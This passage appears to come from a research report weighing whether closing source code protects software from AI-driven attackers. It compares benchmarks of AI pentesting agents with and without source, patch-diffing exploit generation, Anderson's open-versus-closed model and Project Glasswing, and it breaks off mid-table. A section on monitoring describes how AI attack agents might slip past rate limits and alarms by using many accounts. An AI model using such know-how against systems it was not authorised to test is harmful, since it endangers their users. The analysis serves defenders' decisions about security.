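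On the day F5 announced the theft, it also fixed a flaw in BIG-IP's Access Policy Manager, which checks users before letting them reach an application. At the time, F5 thought the flaw only let attackers disrupt the service. Five months later, in March 2026, F5 raised the flaw's severity score from 7.5 to 9.8 out of 10 after new information showed that attackers could use it to run code on the device without logging in. According to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Active Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in F5 BIG-IP Access Policy Manager*, attackers had already done this.

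The Stack (2026) reports the attacks alongside the earlier theft, but no published account establishes that the theft led to the attacks. The attackers could have learned of the flaw from the stolen files, worked it out from F5's update, or found it independently. F5 did not say in its notice when the attacks had begun, so they may have started before the fix. The attackers understood the flaw better than F5 had when it fixed it, even though F5 had the source code.

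F5's October fix worked, so customers who installed it promptly may have been protected. But F5 had said the flaw could only disrupt the service, so some customers may have delayed the update. In April, ThaiCERT's *Over 14,000 F5 BIG-IP APM Systems Exposed Online* (2026) reported that the Shadowserver Foundation, which scans the internet for vulnerable systems, had counted more than 14,000 systems still at risk.

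### Earlier thefts and leaks

Older cases are no clearer about whether leaks increase attacks. In February 2004, part of the source code of Windows 2000 and Windows NT 4.0 appeared on the internet. Within days, someone published a flaw in Internet Explorer 5 that they had found by reading the code. Microsoft said it already knew of the flaw and had fixed it in a later version. One flaw in an old browser is little evidence that the leak increased attacks.

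Symantec confirmed in January 2012 that thieves had taken the source code of several of its products in 2006. It advised customers to switch off one of them, the remote-control program pcAnywhere, until it could issue fixes. Such a disruptive precaution implies that Symantec thought the secrecy of the code had been protecting its customers. But by then the thieves had had the code for more than five years, and no surge in attacks on pcAnywhere had been reported.

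Microsoft reacted differently in December 2020, when it found that the intruders behind the SolarWinds espionage campaign had viewed some of its source code. It said it already assumed attackers knew the source, so their seeing the code did not raise the risk. Microsoft had an obvious interest in reassuring its customers. Still, a company that has planned for the loss of its code is in a better position than one that has to ask customers to switch a product off.

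Measuring a leak's effect by counting attacks before and after it would require a consistent measure of attacks, a known date for the theft and a similar product whose code stayed secret. In F5's case, the intruders had access for at least a year and took a list of flaws along with the code, and the publicity attracted both researchers and other attackers. These cases therefore show neither that source code leaks lead to many more attacks nor that they are harmless.

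### What a security update reveals

Vendors also reveal flaws every time they send out a fix. Suppose the door controller's firmware fails to check whether an appointment is for this clinic, and the company issues an update that adds the check. Anyone with both versions can see that one small part of the program has changed. The new check shows what was missing, and every controller without the update still has the flaw. Neither a private repository nor a contract prevents this comparison, because the company has to give both versions to its customers.

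Researchers automated part of the work of turning software updates into attacks long before language models. In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation Is Possible* (2008), David Brumley and three colleagues compared five Microsoft programs with their updated versions. Their system used the differences to generate inputs that triggered the flaws in the old versions, often within minutes. An input that triggers a flaw is not necessarily a reliable attack, and Brumley and colleagues said their methods would not work in every case. They worried most that people who received an update first could attack those still waiting, because Microsoft sent updates to different computers at different times.

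Anthropic's results from April 2026 suggest how much further AI can take this. Carlini and colleagues call an update "a roadmap to the bug", and say that the time it takes to build an attack is often all that protects people who have not installed it. Mythos selected 40 Linux flaws that had already been fixed, and wrote working attacks for more than half of them. These attacks only helped somebody who could already run programs on the machine, by giving them greater privileges. The two that Anthropic described in detail also needed a setting that most well-protected machines have turned off.

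Linux is open source, so anyone can read the corrected lines of code, usually with the programmer's note explaining the change. With a closed product, an attacker has to find the correction by comparing the binaries from before and after the update. That is harder because an update usually contains many other changes, and recompiling can alter parts of the program that the programmers did not touch.

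Kim and colleagues showed in November that AI can do much of this sorting on a closed product. They built a system called WINDIFFER to learn when Microsoft had fixed each flaw in the parts of Windows they were studying. It compares the binaries before and after an update, and a language model picks out the changes most likely to be security fixes. An AI agent then examines each change in both versions and explains what the flaw was. The researchers checked every report by hand. They identified the 228 fixed flaws this way, without Microsoft's source code, and compared the models' findings with them.

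This is strong evidence that people can find flaws in closed software by comparing its updates. It is less informative about attacks, because Kim and colleagues wanted dates and did not turn the 228 flaws into working attacks. They also do not report how many fixes the system missed, and the Windows files had better symbols than most commercial products. Anthropic's test covers the later stage, from a known flaw to a working attack, but it used open code. Nobody has yet published a comparable test of the whole process on a closed product.

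Customers fix flaws too slowly for this to be safe. Verizon found that in 2025 organisations had completely fixed only 26% of the flaws that CISA lists as known to be used by attackers, down from 38% the year before. The median time to finish a fix rose from 32 days to 43. According to Eclypsium, organisations had dealt with only 12% of these flaws before CISA listed them. Meanwhile, Charrier and colleagues have seen several attacker groups start using flaws sooner after they are disclosed.

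Brumley and colleagues suggested that a vendor could send out an update in encrypted form and release the key once every customer had received it, so that they could all install it at the same time. This would remove the advantage of receiving an update early, but it wouldn't protect a clinic that waits six weeks to install the update because somebody has to test the doors afterwards.

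## What attackers can do with software they never receive

A company that runs its program only on its own servers gives customers no updates to compare. Outsiders have no copy to study unless someone steals the code, as happened to F5. But outsiders can still use the service, and AI agents have found many serious flaws that way.

### What a hosted service reveals

If the clinics' booking server were hosted, each patient's browser would still receive the booking page and the code that makes it work. That code shows which requests the page can send, such as one that fetches an appointment by its number. Many companies also publish instructions for connecting other programs to their service. If the company offers a phone app, anyone can download it and take it apart like any other binary.

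The app that users receive can be almost as useful to an attacker as its source code. *MobileCybench* (2026) tested AI agents on 13 mobile apps, 12 of which relied on a server. Across 125 combinations of agent, app and type of attack, the agents succeeded in 36 with only the app and in 41 when they could see the source code. At least some of these apps are open source, so the models may already have known parts of the code.

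Visible features can also hint at flaws in the code behind them, especially if an AI model wrote the program. Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software*, had six models write web applications and scanned them for flaws. For each model, they made a table linking features, such as logging in or uploading a file, to the flaws that the model tended to write behind them. Someone who knows which model wrote an application can look up its visible features in that model's table to predict its flaws. The researchers tested the predictions on kinds of application that they had left out of the tables. In up to 86% of cases, the predictions included at least one type of flaw that the scanners had found.

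One match is an easy standard to meet, since the table predicted about 13 flaw types per application. Attackers also can't necessarily exploit every flaw a scanner reports. Still, the result weakens Bruce Schneier's prediction that programs an AI writes for a single organisation will be less exposed because outsiders can't read their code.

Hosted services also contain open-source components. Cal.com has called itself the largest project built on Next.js, a public framework for web applications, according to a ZDNet report reproduced on Slashdot. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-71389* (2026), a July notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes a Next.js flaw in older versions of Cal.com's public edition. The flaw let an attacker run code on the server without logging in and received the maximum severity score of 10. The notice doesn't establish that Cal.com's own hosted service was vulnerable,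 but closing Cal.com's code doesn't hide Next.js.

Some components are so common that one flaw can affect much of the web. The programming language PHP runs nearly 70% of websites, according to *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* (Quintin, 2026). That piece appeared in October, after many sites had suddenly gone down amid alarm about PHP. A hosting company can install a fix without waiting for its customers, but AI agents leave it little time. The article that InfoQ summarised calls for faster patching.

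Knowing the component helps an agent a great deal. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation*, tested five agents from the outside on 50 known flaws in web software. The agents identified 48% to 58% of the flaws unaided, and 84% to 90% with a library of information about known attacks. If an agent failed to identify a flaw, the researchers told it which one was there and asked it to carry out the attack. With the library, the best agent succeeded on 90%. Identifying the flaw from the software's replies was therefore often the main obstacle. No such library exists for an undiscovered flaw in code that only the vendor has seen.

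### Hex Security's two figures

Huzaifa Ahmad of Hex Security has published two very different figures for how much open code helps an attacker. The smaller one is in *AI Is Finding Critical Vulnerabilities Faster Than Teams Can Fix Them*, a guest post on Cal.com's blog. He reported that access to source code increased detection of flaws by about 20% on a public set of practice programs made by XBOW, a company that sells AI security testing. WhyOps dates the post to 13 April, the day before Cal.com announced that it was closing its code.

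The larger figure, that open applications are 5 to 10 times easier to exploit, appeared in ZDNet's report by 15 April, in a quotation that Cal.com supplied with no data or method. The 20% figure was probably not a later correction. If WhyOps's date is right, Ahmad had published it before Cal.com used the larger figure to defend its decision.

The two figures could both be true because they measure different things. An agent might find nearly as many flaws without the source but need several times as long to exploit them. Ahmad cited a test only for the 20% figure, which is hard to interpret because he did not give the model, the number of runs or the number of flaws found. He also did not say whether he meant 20% more flaws or 20 percentage points more. If the agents found 50 of 100 flaws without the source, they would find 60 with it on the first reading and 70 on the second.

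XBOW's practice programs also complicate the comparison:

- XBOW built them for testing from the outside, so it had no reason to remove comments and variable names that point to the flaw. ZeroPath's *Towards Actual SAST Benchmarks* describes taking these hints out before testing tools that read source. If Hex left them in, source access would look more useful than it is.
- Several versions are in use, and 39 of the original programs no longer build, according to pwnkit's *how to read an ai pentest benchmark leaderboard* (2026). Ahmad did not name the version he used.
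- Good testers already do well on them from outside, which leaves little room for improvement. Shannon's *benchmark results*, published for an AI testing tool with the same name as the mathematician, puts the success rate of leading agents and human experts at about 85% without source. Shannon solved 96% with source and without the hints.

The Shannon page warns against comparing its two figures directly, but they illustrate how much the choice of measure matters. Going from 85% to 96% means finding only 13% more flaws, yet missing almost three quarters fewer.

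Ahmad's post argues that companies need continuous testing whether their code is open or closed, a conclusion that would benefit Hex, which sells AI security testing. But Ahmad also wrote that closed systems "cannot rely on obscurity", a more cautious position than the one Cal.com took from him.

His post also reports tests of live systems at 28 companies over 90 days, in which Hex's agents found about 2,000 flaws. Ahmad rated 829 of them, or 44.6%, as high or critical in severity. The most common type, with 177 cases, let someone see or change another user's data by altering an identifier in a request. Another 105 let people use sensitive functions without logging in. According to Ahmad, the agents confirmed every flaw with a working proof of concept.

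These results suggest that many live systems have serious flaws. But Ahmad doesn't say which of the 28 companies gave Hex their source code, so the results don't show how much an outsider would have found.

### The same services with and without source

David and Gervais (2026) provide better evidence in *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks*. They built 20 small services, each with one flaw, and ran AI agents against them 600 times. The agents could always send requests to the running service, and in half the runs they could also read its source code. The agents found and confirmed the flaw in 67.0% of runs with the source code and 32.7% without it.

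The average combines two kinds of service with very different results. On the ten web applications, the agents succeeded in 88% of runs with source and 61% without. On the ten network services written in C, a language that compiles to machine code, they succeeded in 46% with source and 5% without. Agents with source were therefore about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on web applications and about ten times as likely on the compiled services. Ahmad's larger figure is close to the ratio for compiled services, but Cal.com's product is a web application.

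The results also depended on the flaw. Each percentage in the table comes from 15 runs.

| Flaw | Kind of service | Confirmed with source | Confirmed without source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Login form passes unsafe input to the database | Web | 100% | 100% |
| Download page gives out files it should not | Web | 100% | 100% |
| Account page shows other people's accounts | Web | 73% | 67% |
| Service accepts login tokens with an invalid signature | Web | 100% | 40% |
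| Data interface lacks a permission check | Web | 53% | 20% |
| Money transfers follow faulty rules | Compiled | 33% | 13% |
| Program contains a fixed privileged password | Compiled | 73% | 0% |
| Program reads memory outside the intended area | Compiled | 100% | 0% |

An outsider can most easily find a flaw that shows in the service's replies. If a patient asks for appointment 1,042 and receives someone else's details, the patient can see the mistake without the source code. But a password that a programmer left in the booking server doesn't affect its normal replies, so an outsider would have to guess it. pwnkit's *White-box Mode* similarly reports that source code helps most when the path to the flaw runs through code that web replies don't reveal.

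These services had only 15 to 44 lines of code, which an agent can read almost at once. Access to source code could have quite a different effect in a product with hundreds of thousands of lines. The models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4 and Kimi K2, were also well behind the best models of late 2026.

David and Gervais found that repeated attempts can partly make up for missing source code. Without source, a single agent succeeded in 33% of runs, while a group of three working independently succeeded in 53%. With source, going from one agent to three raised success only from 68% to 75%. An attacker who can't read the code therefore gains more from trying again, and on a hosted service every new attempt goes through the vendor's machines.

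Security companies have compared testing with and without source code on larger programs. Escape ran its testing tool on two open-source web applications, Photoview and Fider. Access to source code raised the number of confirmed findings from 12 to 28 on Photoview, but only from 26 to 28 on Fider. Most of the extra findings were medium or low severity, and Escape reports that testing without the source code missed no high-severity flaw that the code would have revealed. In Escape's internal tests, the average gain from source code was 32%.

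Brown reports a much larger figure in *Why code access drives higher ROI in AI Pentesting*, published by the security company Aikido. Across more than 1,000 AI penetration tests, those with access to source code found seven times as many high-severity and critical flaws as those without. But Brown compared tests of different systems, and the customers who shared their code may have had more complex products or bought more thorough tests. Aikido also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells testing that uses source code.

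Aikido paid the security firm Doyensec to compare Aikido's tool, which reads source code, with XBOW's, which tests software from the outside. Aikido's tool found 49 flaws in Photoview and Fider, and XBOW's found 31. Only three flaws appeared on both lists, so the tools differed in much more than access to source code.

XBOW's *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) describes tests of Anthropic's Mythos model on old versions of open-source web applications with known flaws. Mythos did worse without access to the live site than without the source code, even though every flaw was visible in the code. It did best with both. XBOW sells tests of live sites, so it has as much interest in this result as Aikido has in the opposite one. But the result fits Lee and colleagues' Windows tests, in which agents proved many more flaws once they could run the software.

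The controlled comparisons suggest that hiding a web application's source makes an AI attacker miss a moderate share of the flaws it would otherwise find. The share missed is probably much larger for compiled network services, although the evidence for that comes from ten tiny programs.

### Results from live services

AI agents have also found serious flaws in companies' live services. *we built a hackbot* (Thacker and JD, 2026) describes an agent that found 126 flaws in five months through bug bounty programmes. One flaw exposed the data of every customer of a money-transfer company. Thacker and JD write that since December 2025 a skilled hacker has been able to spend hundreds of dollars on AI and earn thousands in rewards.

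PentesterLab (2026) reports that the hackers rated 88 of the 126 flaws as high or critical. Companies had accepted or were still considering 77 of the reports, and had closed 14 as unimportant or not applicable. The other 35 duplicated earlier reports. So when one outsider can find a flaw, others often can too, and not all of them will report it.

Another agent, made by XBOW, reached first place in the US ranking of the bug bounty platform HackerOne after reporting 285 vulnerabilities, according to NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*. These counts show that agents can succeed without a copy of the program, but they don't measure how often agents fail. The agents' operators could also choose targets where they expected to do well.

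In a more controlled trial, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had seven AI agents and ten professionals test the security of a university network of about 8,000 machines (*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*). The agents were good at checking many machines systematically, and some versions of the researchers' own agent cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. But the agents raised more false alarms and struggled with graphical interfaces.

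Thacker and JD had the same trouble with false alarms. About 80% of their agent's raw findings were wrong, and adding a second agent to disprove them reduced this only to about 60%. On a hosted service, an attacker has to send another suspicious request to check each false lead.

Staying logged in was an even bigger obstacle. At one point the agent used 80% of its tokens trying to log in. Once its makers had solved this, it began to find flaws in the rules about who may see or change what. It found these access-control flaws in live services, although Brown describes them as invisible without source code.

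### Monitoring and limits on attempts

A vendor that hosts its program can record requests, slow down anyone who sends too many, and block accounts that behave suspiciously. There is little direct evidence of how well these measures work against AI agents. Yu and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents did substantially worse when web filters blocked their requests, error messages took an unusual form, or the connection was unstable, but they did not measure those effects separately. The hackbot's login problems suggest that ordinary account checks can also slow an agent down, though its makers eventually got past them.

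The bug bounty results are little evidence of how well monitoring works, because companies that invite strangers to test their services have less reason to block them. Uninvited attackers might get just as far against a vendor that doesn't watch closely, but close monitoring could stop them much earlier.

Monitoring could stop attackers who need many actions, but only if someone acts on the alarms. Ziegler's main test allowed an agent 80 actions to find and prove a flaw. If each action had an independent 1% chance of setting off an alarm that led the vendor to block the attacker, the attacker would have a 45% chance of completing all 80 (0.99⁸⁰). With a 5% chance of an alarm per action, that would fall to less than 2%.

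How well a limit on requests works depends on how easily an attacker can get more accounts. Suppose finding a flaw in the booking server takes 100,000 requests, and the company allows each account ten a minute. One account would need about a week, but 50 accounts would need less than three and a half hours. The company could make extra accounts harder to get by checking each patient's identity before opening one. But a very low limit would also block a receptionist who books for a whole clinic on a busy morning.

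Monitoring works much better if the code is also secret. If anyone could download the booking server, an attacker could make all 80 attempts on their own copy and send the clinic's server only the one that worked. The vendor's records would then show a single strange request, perhaps too late to stop the attack. For web applications, secrecy probably protects customers more by forcing attackers to make their mistakes where the vendor can see them than by hiding the program's logic.

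Closing its code gives Cal.com only part of this benefit, because attackers can still practise on Cal.diy or an old public copy. But where the hosted code has changed, attacks that work on those copies may fail on Cal.com's servers, and the company has a chance to notice them.

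## Whether closing costs defenders more than attackers

Closing a program's source also hinders the outsiders who would have reported its flaws. If it hinders them as much as it hinders attackers, closing Cal.com's source makes its customers no safer. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge University, worked out when the two effects cancel out. He developed the argument in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent* (2005).

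### Why openness can help both sides equally

Anderson took his model from engineers who test safety-critical software. If a tester comes across a particular flaw at a rate E, the chance that it survives a time t of testing is e^(−Et), which eventually becomes tiny. But a large program has flaws of every degree of difficulty, and testers usually find the easy ones first, so each further flaw takes longer to find. Anderson showed that after a time t, the next flaw turns up at a rate of about K/t, where K depends on the quality of the original code. Doubling the testing time therefore halves the rate. The formula fits a program with about as many flaws that take 10 to 100 hours to find as flaws that take 100 to 1,000.

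Now suppose that nobody has the source, not even the vendor's own testers, and every flaw takes λ (lambda) times as long to find. Testing for a time t finds only as many flaws as testing for t/λ did before, so more survive. Somebody with the source would find the surviving flaws at a rate of λK/t. But attackers don't have the source either and are λ times slower, so their rate is K/t, the same as before.

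The table shows this calculation for λ = 3. The other figures are invented: K is 20, and people have tested the program for 10,000 hours, including 2,000 by the vendor's employees. "Effective testing" counts three hours without the source as one hour with it.

| Who has the source | Effective testing | Attacker's average time to find a flaw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 10,000 hours | 500 hours |
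| Nobody | 3,333 hours | 500 hours |
| All the testers, but no attackers | 10,000 hours | 1,500 hours |
| Only employees, and outsiders go on testing without it | 4,667 hours | 700 hours |
| Only employees, and outsiders stop testing | 2,000 hours | 300 hours |

If closing the source slows only the attackers, the rate at which they find flaws falls to K/(λt), so with λ = 3 they need three times as long. If it drives away the outsiders who did most of the testing, attackers find flaws sooner than they would have with the source. Anderson's formula implies that closing helps only if the program keeps more than 1/λ of the effective testing it would have had in the open, or a third when λ = 3.

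The size of λ therefore matters to both sides. Anderson cites an estimate of 3 to 5 for mature systems. In David and Gervais's tests of AI agents, access to source code made success about 1.4 times as likely on web applications and about ten times as likely on compiled services. These ratios compare success rates, not search times, so they are only a rough substitute for λ. Taken at face value, they mean that a web application must keep about 71% of its effective testing to gain from closing its source, while a compiled service must keep only about 10%. By this measure, Cal.com, which sells a web application, could lose much less outside help than the vendor of a compiled service before closing its source left it worse off.

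Anderson doubted that a vendor would gain much from being the only one able to read its source. A large product might have dozens of employees testing it before release and tens of thousands of outsiders testing it afterwards. He argued that even with λ at 100, the outsiders' work would soon outweigh the employees'. AI weakens this point, because a vendor can now run a thousand searches of its own source without hiring anyone. A smaller product, such as a booking system for clinics, probably never had thousands of outside testers, so its maker might do most of the useful testing itself and lose little by closing the source.

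### What upsets the balance

Anderson said that the two sides are equal only "in an ideal world". His model assumes many independent flaws that people find at random and fix immediately. He expected real products to violate these assumptions, and thought the theorem was useful mainly for showing which differences between open and closed software matter.

Some of the differences he listed favour closed software. When a researcher publishes a new kind of attack, anyone can read the Linux source to see whether it applies, whereas testing the idea on Windows takes more work. Attackers can also see from the source which parts are new, and experienced testers know that new code contains most of the flaws. Openness also costs the vendor money, because outside testers who have the source find more flaws, and the vendor's staff have to fix many more of them to reach the same reliability.

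Other differences favour open software. Programmers may write more carefully if they know strangers will read their work, which would lower K from the start. Companies may also delay fixing flaws that nobody else can see. Anderson's team dealt with security vendors that issued fixes only when forced to, for example by television coverage. One vendor spent an entire nine-month grace period arguing about which department was to blame.

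Secrecy can also keep people from looking for flaws at all. Banks had used special processors to protect cash-machine PINs for about 20 years, and few people outside the payment industry paid attention to them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others quickly found many more, and Anderson judged that the technology had become largely ineffective. The processors had clearly received little hostile testing, though nobody knows whether a published design would have done better.

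### Comparisons of real products

In a rough comparison, Anderson noted that Windows and Linux each had about 50 reported vulnerabilities a year, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users. If every user were a tester, Windows should have been 10 to 20 times more reliable. He concluded that Linux must have made up the difference with better code or more effective testing. But most users never test anything or report a flaw, so the number of users is a poor measure of testing.

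In *Is Open Source Security a Myth?* (2011), Guido Schryen compared the published vulnerabilities of 17 widely used programs, eight open and nine closed. He found no significant difference in how often new vulnerabilities appeared. How well vendors fixed them depended more on the vendor than on whether the code was open. But the sample is small, and the number of published flaws depends on how many people look for them and how much the vendor discloses, so a closed product with many undiscovered flaws would look safe on this measure.

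Sam Ransbotham studied two years of alerts from systems that watch company networks for intruders in *An Empirical Analysis of Exploitation Attempts based on Vulnerabilities in Open Source Software* (2010). He found that attackers tried to exploit flaws in open-source software sooner and more often than flaws in closed software. This supports the claim that source code helps attackers once they know a flaw exists. But the alerts recorded attempts, not successful break-ins, and the systems could detect only attacks they had already been programmed to recognise. The study therefore provides little evidence about flaws that only the attacker knows.

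Both studies also predate AI models that could search code. Anderson suggested a better test, which was to follow a program that had split into an open and a closed version. Cal.com's main product and Cal.diy have been such a pair since April. Comparing them would be difficult because they have different users and Cal.com's paid staff work mainly on one of them.

### Vendors that search their own source

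Anthropic gave early access to Mythos through a programme called Project Glasswing. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so the programme covered both open and closed software. It is the best available evidence of what a vendor can do with AI and full access to its own source code.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first weeks. Several partners said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious, and considered the model's false alarm rate better than human testers'. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations would join.

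By October the total was much larger. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that partners in the programme found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had found another 5,500 by October. The partner figure comes from a survey that only some partners answered, and Anthropic expected the true effect to be at least five times as large.

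These numbers come from a company that sells the models, and outsiders can check few of them. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, posted in June, Bruce Schneier accepted that the programme was finding many flaws but thought there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic would not release details. Even a much lower total would show that vendors had many flaws they could find by themselves. Losing outside reviewers is therefore less serious for a vendor with access to such a model than it was when Anderson wrote.

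Smaller vendors have had less access, but that is changing. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports that since August, business customers have been able to get their code scanned by the newer Mythos 5, though they receive only the results and can't use the model directly. A company with private code can therefore buy a search that few volunteers could match.

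### Whether both sides find the same flaws

Finding and fixing a flaw protects customers only if an attacker would otherwise have found it. Anderson gives the example of a system with a million flaws, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average. An attacker needs only one flaw and will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who searches for a million hours has about a 0.1% chance of finding that same flaw. In such a system, searching the source first does very little to protect customers, whether the source is open or closed.

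Recent evidence suggests that AI searches overlap much more than this. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of its findings in open-source software. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the number of findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 in early September to 1,670 in early November. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, attributes the rise to other people finding and fixing the flaws while they waited in Anthropic's queue. Some of the duplicates may instead be repeats within Anthropic's own list.

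Anthropic seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the time between reporting a flaw and publishing it from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting in 2027. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) attributes the change to the greater chance that someone else will find the same flaw with AI.

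A vendor that searches its private source first can remove some of the flaws an attacker would have found, but it can't tell how many. The number depends on how often attackers and defenders find the same flaws, and the overlap is far from complete. In Kim and colleagues' Windows tests, 58 of 146 flaws turned up in only one set of runs.

### Sharing the cost of searching open code

Openness has an economic advantage that Anderson's formula leaves out. If a thousand companies use the same open component, one thorough AI search can serve them all. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD cost less than $20,000, which would be less than $20 each if a thousand companies shared it. If each company had written its own private version, equally thorough searches at $20,000 each would cost $20 million in total.

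Outside money makes the advantage larger. The programme began with $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations, according to Willison (2026) in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. The Next Web reports another $35 million in credits for open-source work in August. Defenders also share some repairs. The software company Red Hat's Lightwell project had dealt with 400 open-source vulnerabilities by October, according to Poireault (2026) in *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*. All Red Hat's customers can now use the project's clearinghouse.

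Users who share a component are also tempted to leave securing it to others. Anderson cites work by the economist Hal Varian showing that people put in too little effort when security depends on the sum of what everyone does. A component may therefore get much less scrutiny than its number of users would suggest. Anderson's example is Linux drivers for smartcards, which volunteers were unlikely to study as closely as a hostile government might.

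The money also goes mainly to software that many others depend on. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, a free scanning service, accepts established projects that are critical to infrastructure and users' security. An encryption library might qualify, but a clinic booking system probably wouldn't, so its maker would lose little of this help by closing its code. The maker would still benefit from searches of the open components in its product, because those remain public either way.

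Opening the code could still attract volunteers or researchers with their own AI models. ControlPlane's researcher, for example, could scan 349 public-sector codebases only because they were publicly available. A vendor that closes its code loses such people, and a licence that bans analysis drives away more of them.

### More reports than maintainers can handle

For much of 2025, open-source maintainers complained about worthless AI-written security reports. By April 2026 the reports had improved, and the problem was now their volume. Willison quotes Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, as saying that all open-source projects were now getting AI-made reports that were "good" and "real". Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used file-transfer program, described a "plain security report tsunami" that took up hours of his day.

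Anthropic's May update says that some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes, and that a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average. Human review also slowed Anthropic. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that staff and contractors had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. The new service, OSS Scanner, avoids this delay by sending unreviewed reports to projects that ask for them, which leaves the checking to maintainers. Anthropic says it built the service for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

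Sources disagree about how much of this checking is wasted. Outside reviewers confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 findings they examined, or 94.2%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). But Cornelißen points out in *Glasswing* (2026) that reviewers had examined only about 17% of all the findings, and that the rate counts as valid both duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix. Curl's maintainers confirmed a much smaller share. VulnCheck reports that they rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess nine. Curl has been examined unusually closely, so other projects may get more useful reports.

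Since 26 October, the curl project has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity security flaws only in public, because of what it called an "avalanche". The maintainers no longer have to handle these reports confidentially, but attackers can now read them as soon as the maintainers can.

A company with closed source avoids much of this load, which is the saving Anderson described. It can also choose how many AI searches to run, and stop when its programmers have enough to do. Attackers don't stop at that point, so the company is better off only if its closed source slows them enough.

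### Whether repairs keep up

The figures for repairs are much less complete than those for discoveries.

| Software | Flaws reported or confirmed | Flaws fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firefox 150, an open-source browser | 271 | 271 |
| 680 open-source projects that Anthropic scanned | 5,087 | 629 |
| Glasswing partners, April to July | At least 129,000 | No total published |
| Anthropic's own internal systems | No total published | More than 18,000 |
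| Customers of Anthropic's code-scanning tool, first three weeks | No total published | More than 2,100 |

Maintainers of the 680 open-source projects had fixed 629, or about 12%, of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. VulnCheck counts 217 fixes and calls the result a "staggering failure". According to Cornelißen, the counts differ because the 217 are entries that the ledger marks as fixed, while the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have published a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. The public part of the ledger grew from 2,736 entries to 7,349 between early September and early November, so maintainers had probably had many of the reports for less than two months.

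EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) puts that figure beside the 629 open-source fixes, but the comparison does not show that closed software gets repaired faster. The internal issues may be quite different from flaws in published programs. Anthropic also did not say how many internal issues it had found, so outsiders cannot tell whether it fixed nearly all of them or a small fraction.

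Firefox is the most informative case because its source is open, yet Mozilla, which pays its developers, fixed all 271 flaws for a single release. Anthropic similarly says its scanning customers were fast because they were fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. Having paid staff responsible for the code seems to matter more than whether outsiders can read it. Cal.com had such staff before it closed its source. NHS England lacked the capacity to maintain its software, according to Digital Health News' source, and making the repositories private doesn't add capacity.

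Slow repairs undermine one of Anderson's assumptions, that people fix flaws as soon as they find them. Suppose a project receives 50 valid reports a month but has time to fix only ten of the flaws. The other 40 reports don't protect users yet, and attackers with similar models may find the same flaws. If the owner closed the source and could still find ten flaws a month by itself, it would make just as many repairs while attackers searched more slowly. Losing outside reviewers would then do defenders little harm, unless those reviewers were also writing fixes. This is a better argument for closing than Pumfleet's comparison with a vault, but it applies only if the owner keeps repairing flaws at the same speed.

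Open projects also have to publish their fixes. PentesterLab describes two cases from July, involving the data-handling library Fastjson and the website software WordPress, in which other people built working attacks before the original researchers published the details. Maintainers used to hide a security fix among unrelated changes so that it would take longer to understand. PentesterLab doubts that this still works, because a language model can read through thousands of changed lines that would tire a human reader.

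A company that hosts its own closed program keeps its repairs private, but its customers can't see whether it has made any. Cornelißen notes that outsiders can't measure what Glasswing partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products. The vendors Anderson dealt with had often used that privacy to avoid making repairs until someone forced them to.

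## How long secrecy lasts

How much slow repairs matter depends partly on how long a closed product's workings stay secret. Companies and governments were hiding the designs of phones, transport cards, radios and voting machines long before AI could help uncover them. Most of the well-documented cases involve ciphers, which are much smaller than typical programs. Learning a cipher's design is also different from finding a mistake in it, so these cases are only a rough guide to how long secrecy could protect a company like Cal.com.

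### Six secrets that came out

| Secret design | Came into use | Publicly exposed | How outsiders learned it | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CSS, the encryption on DVDs | 1996 | 1999 | Reverse engineering of a software player | Programs for copying DVDs spread widely |
| A5/1, the cipher for GSM phone calls | 1991 | 1994 in outline, 1999 in full | A leak, then reverse engineering of a phone | One PC could recover the key to a call |
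| KeeLoq, used in car and garage remotes | Mid-1980s | 2006 | A leaked document | Researchers copied remote controls |
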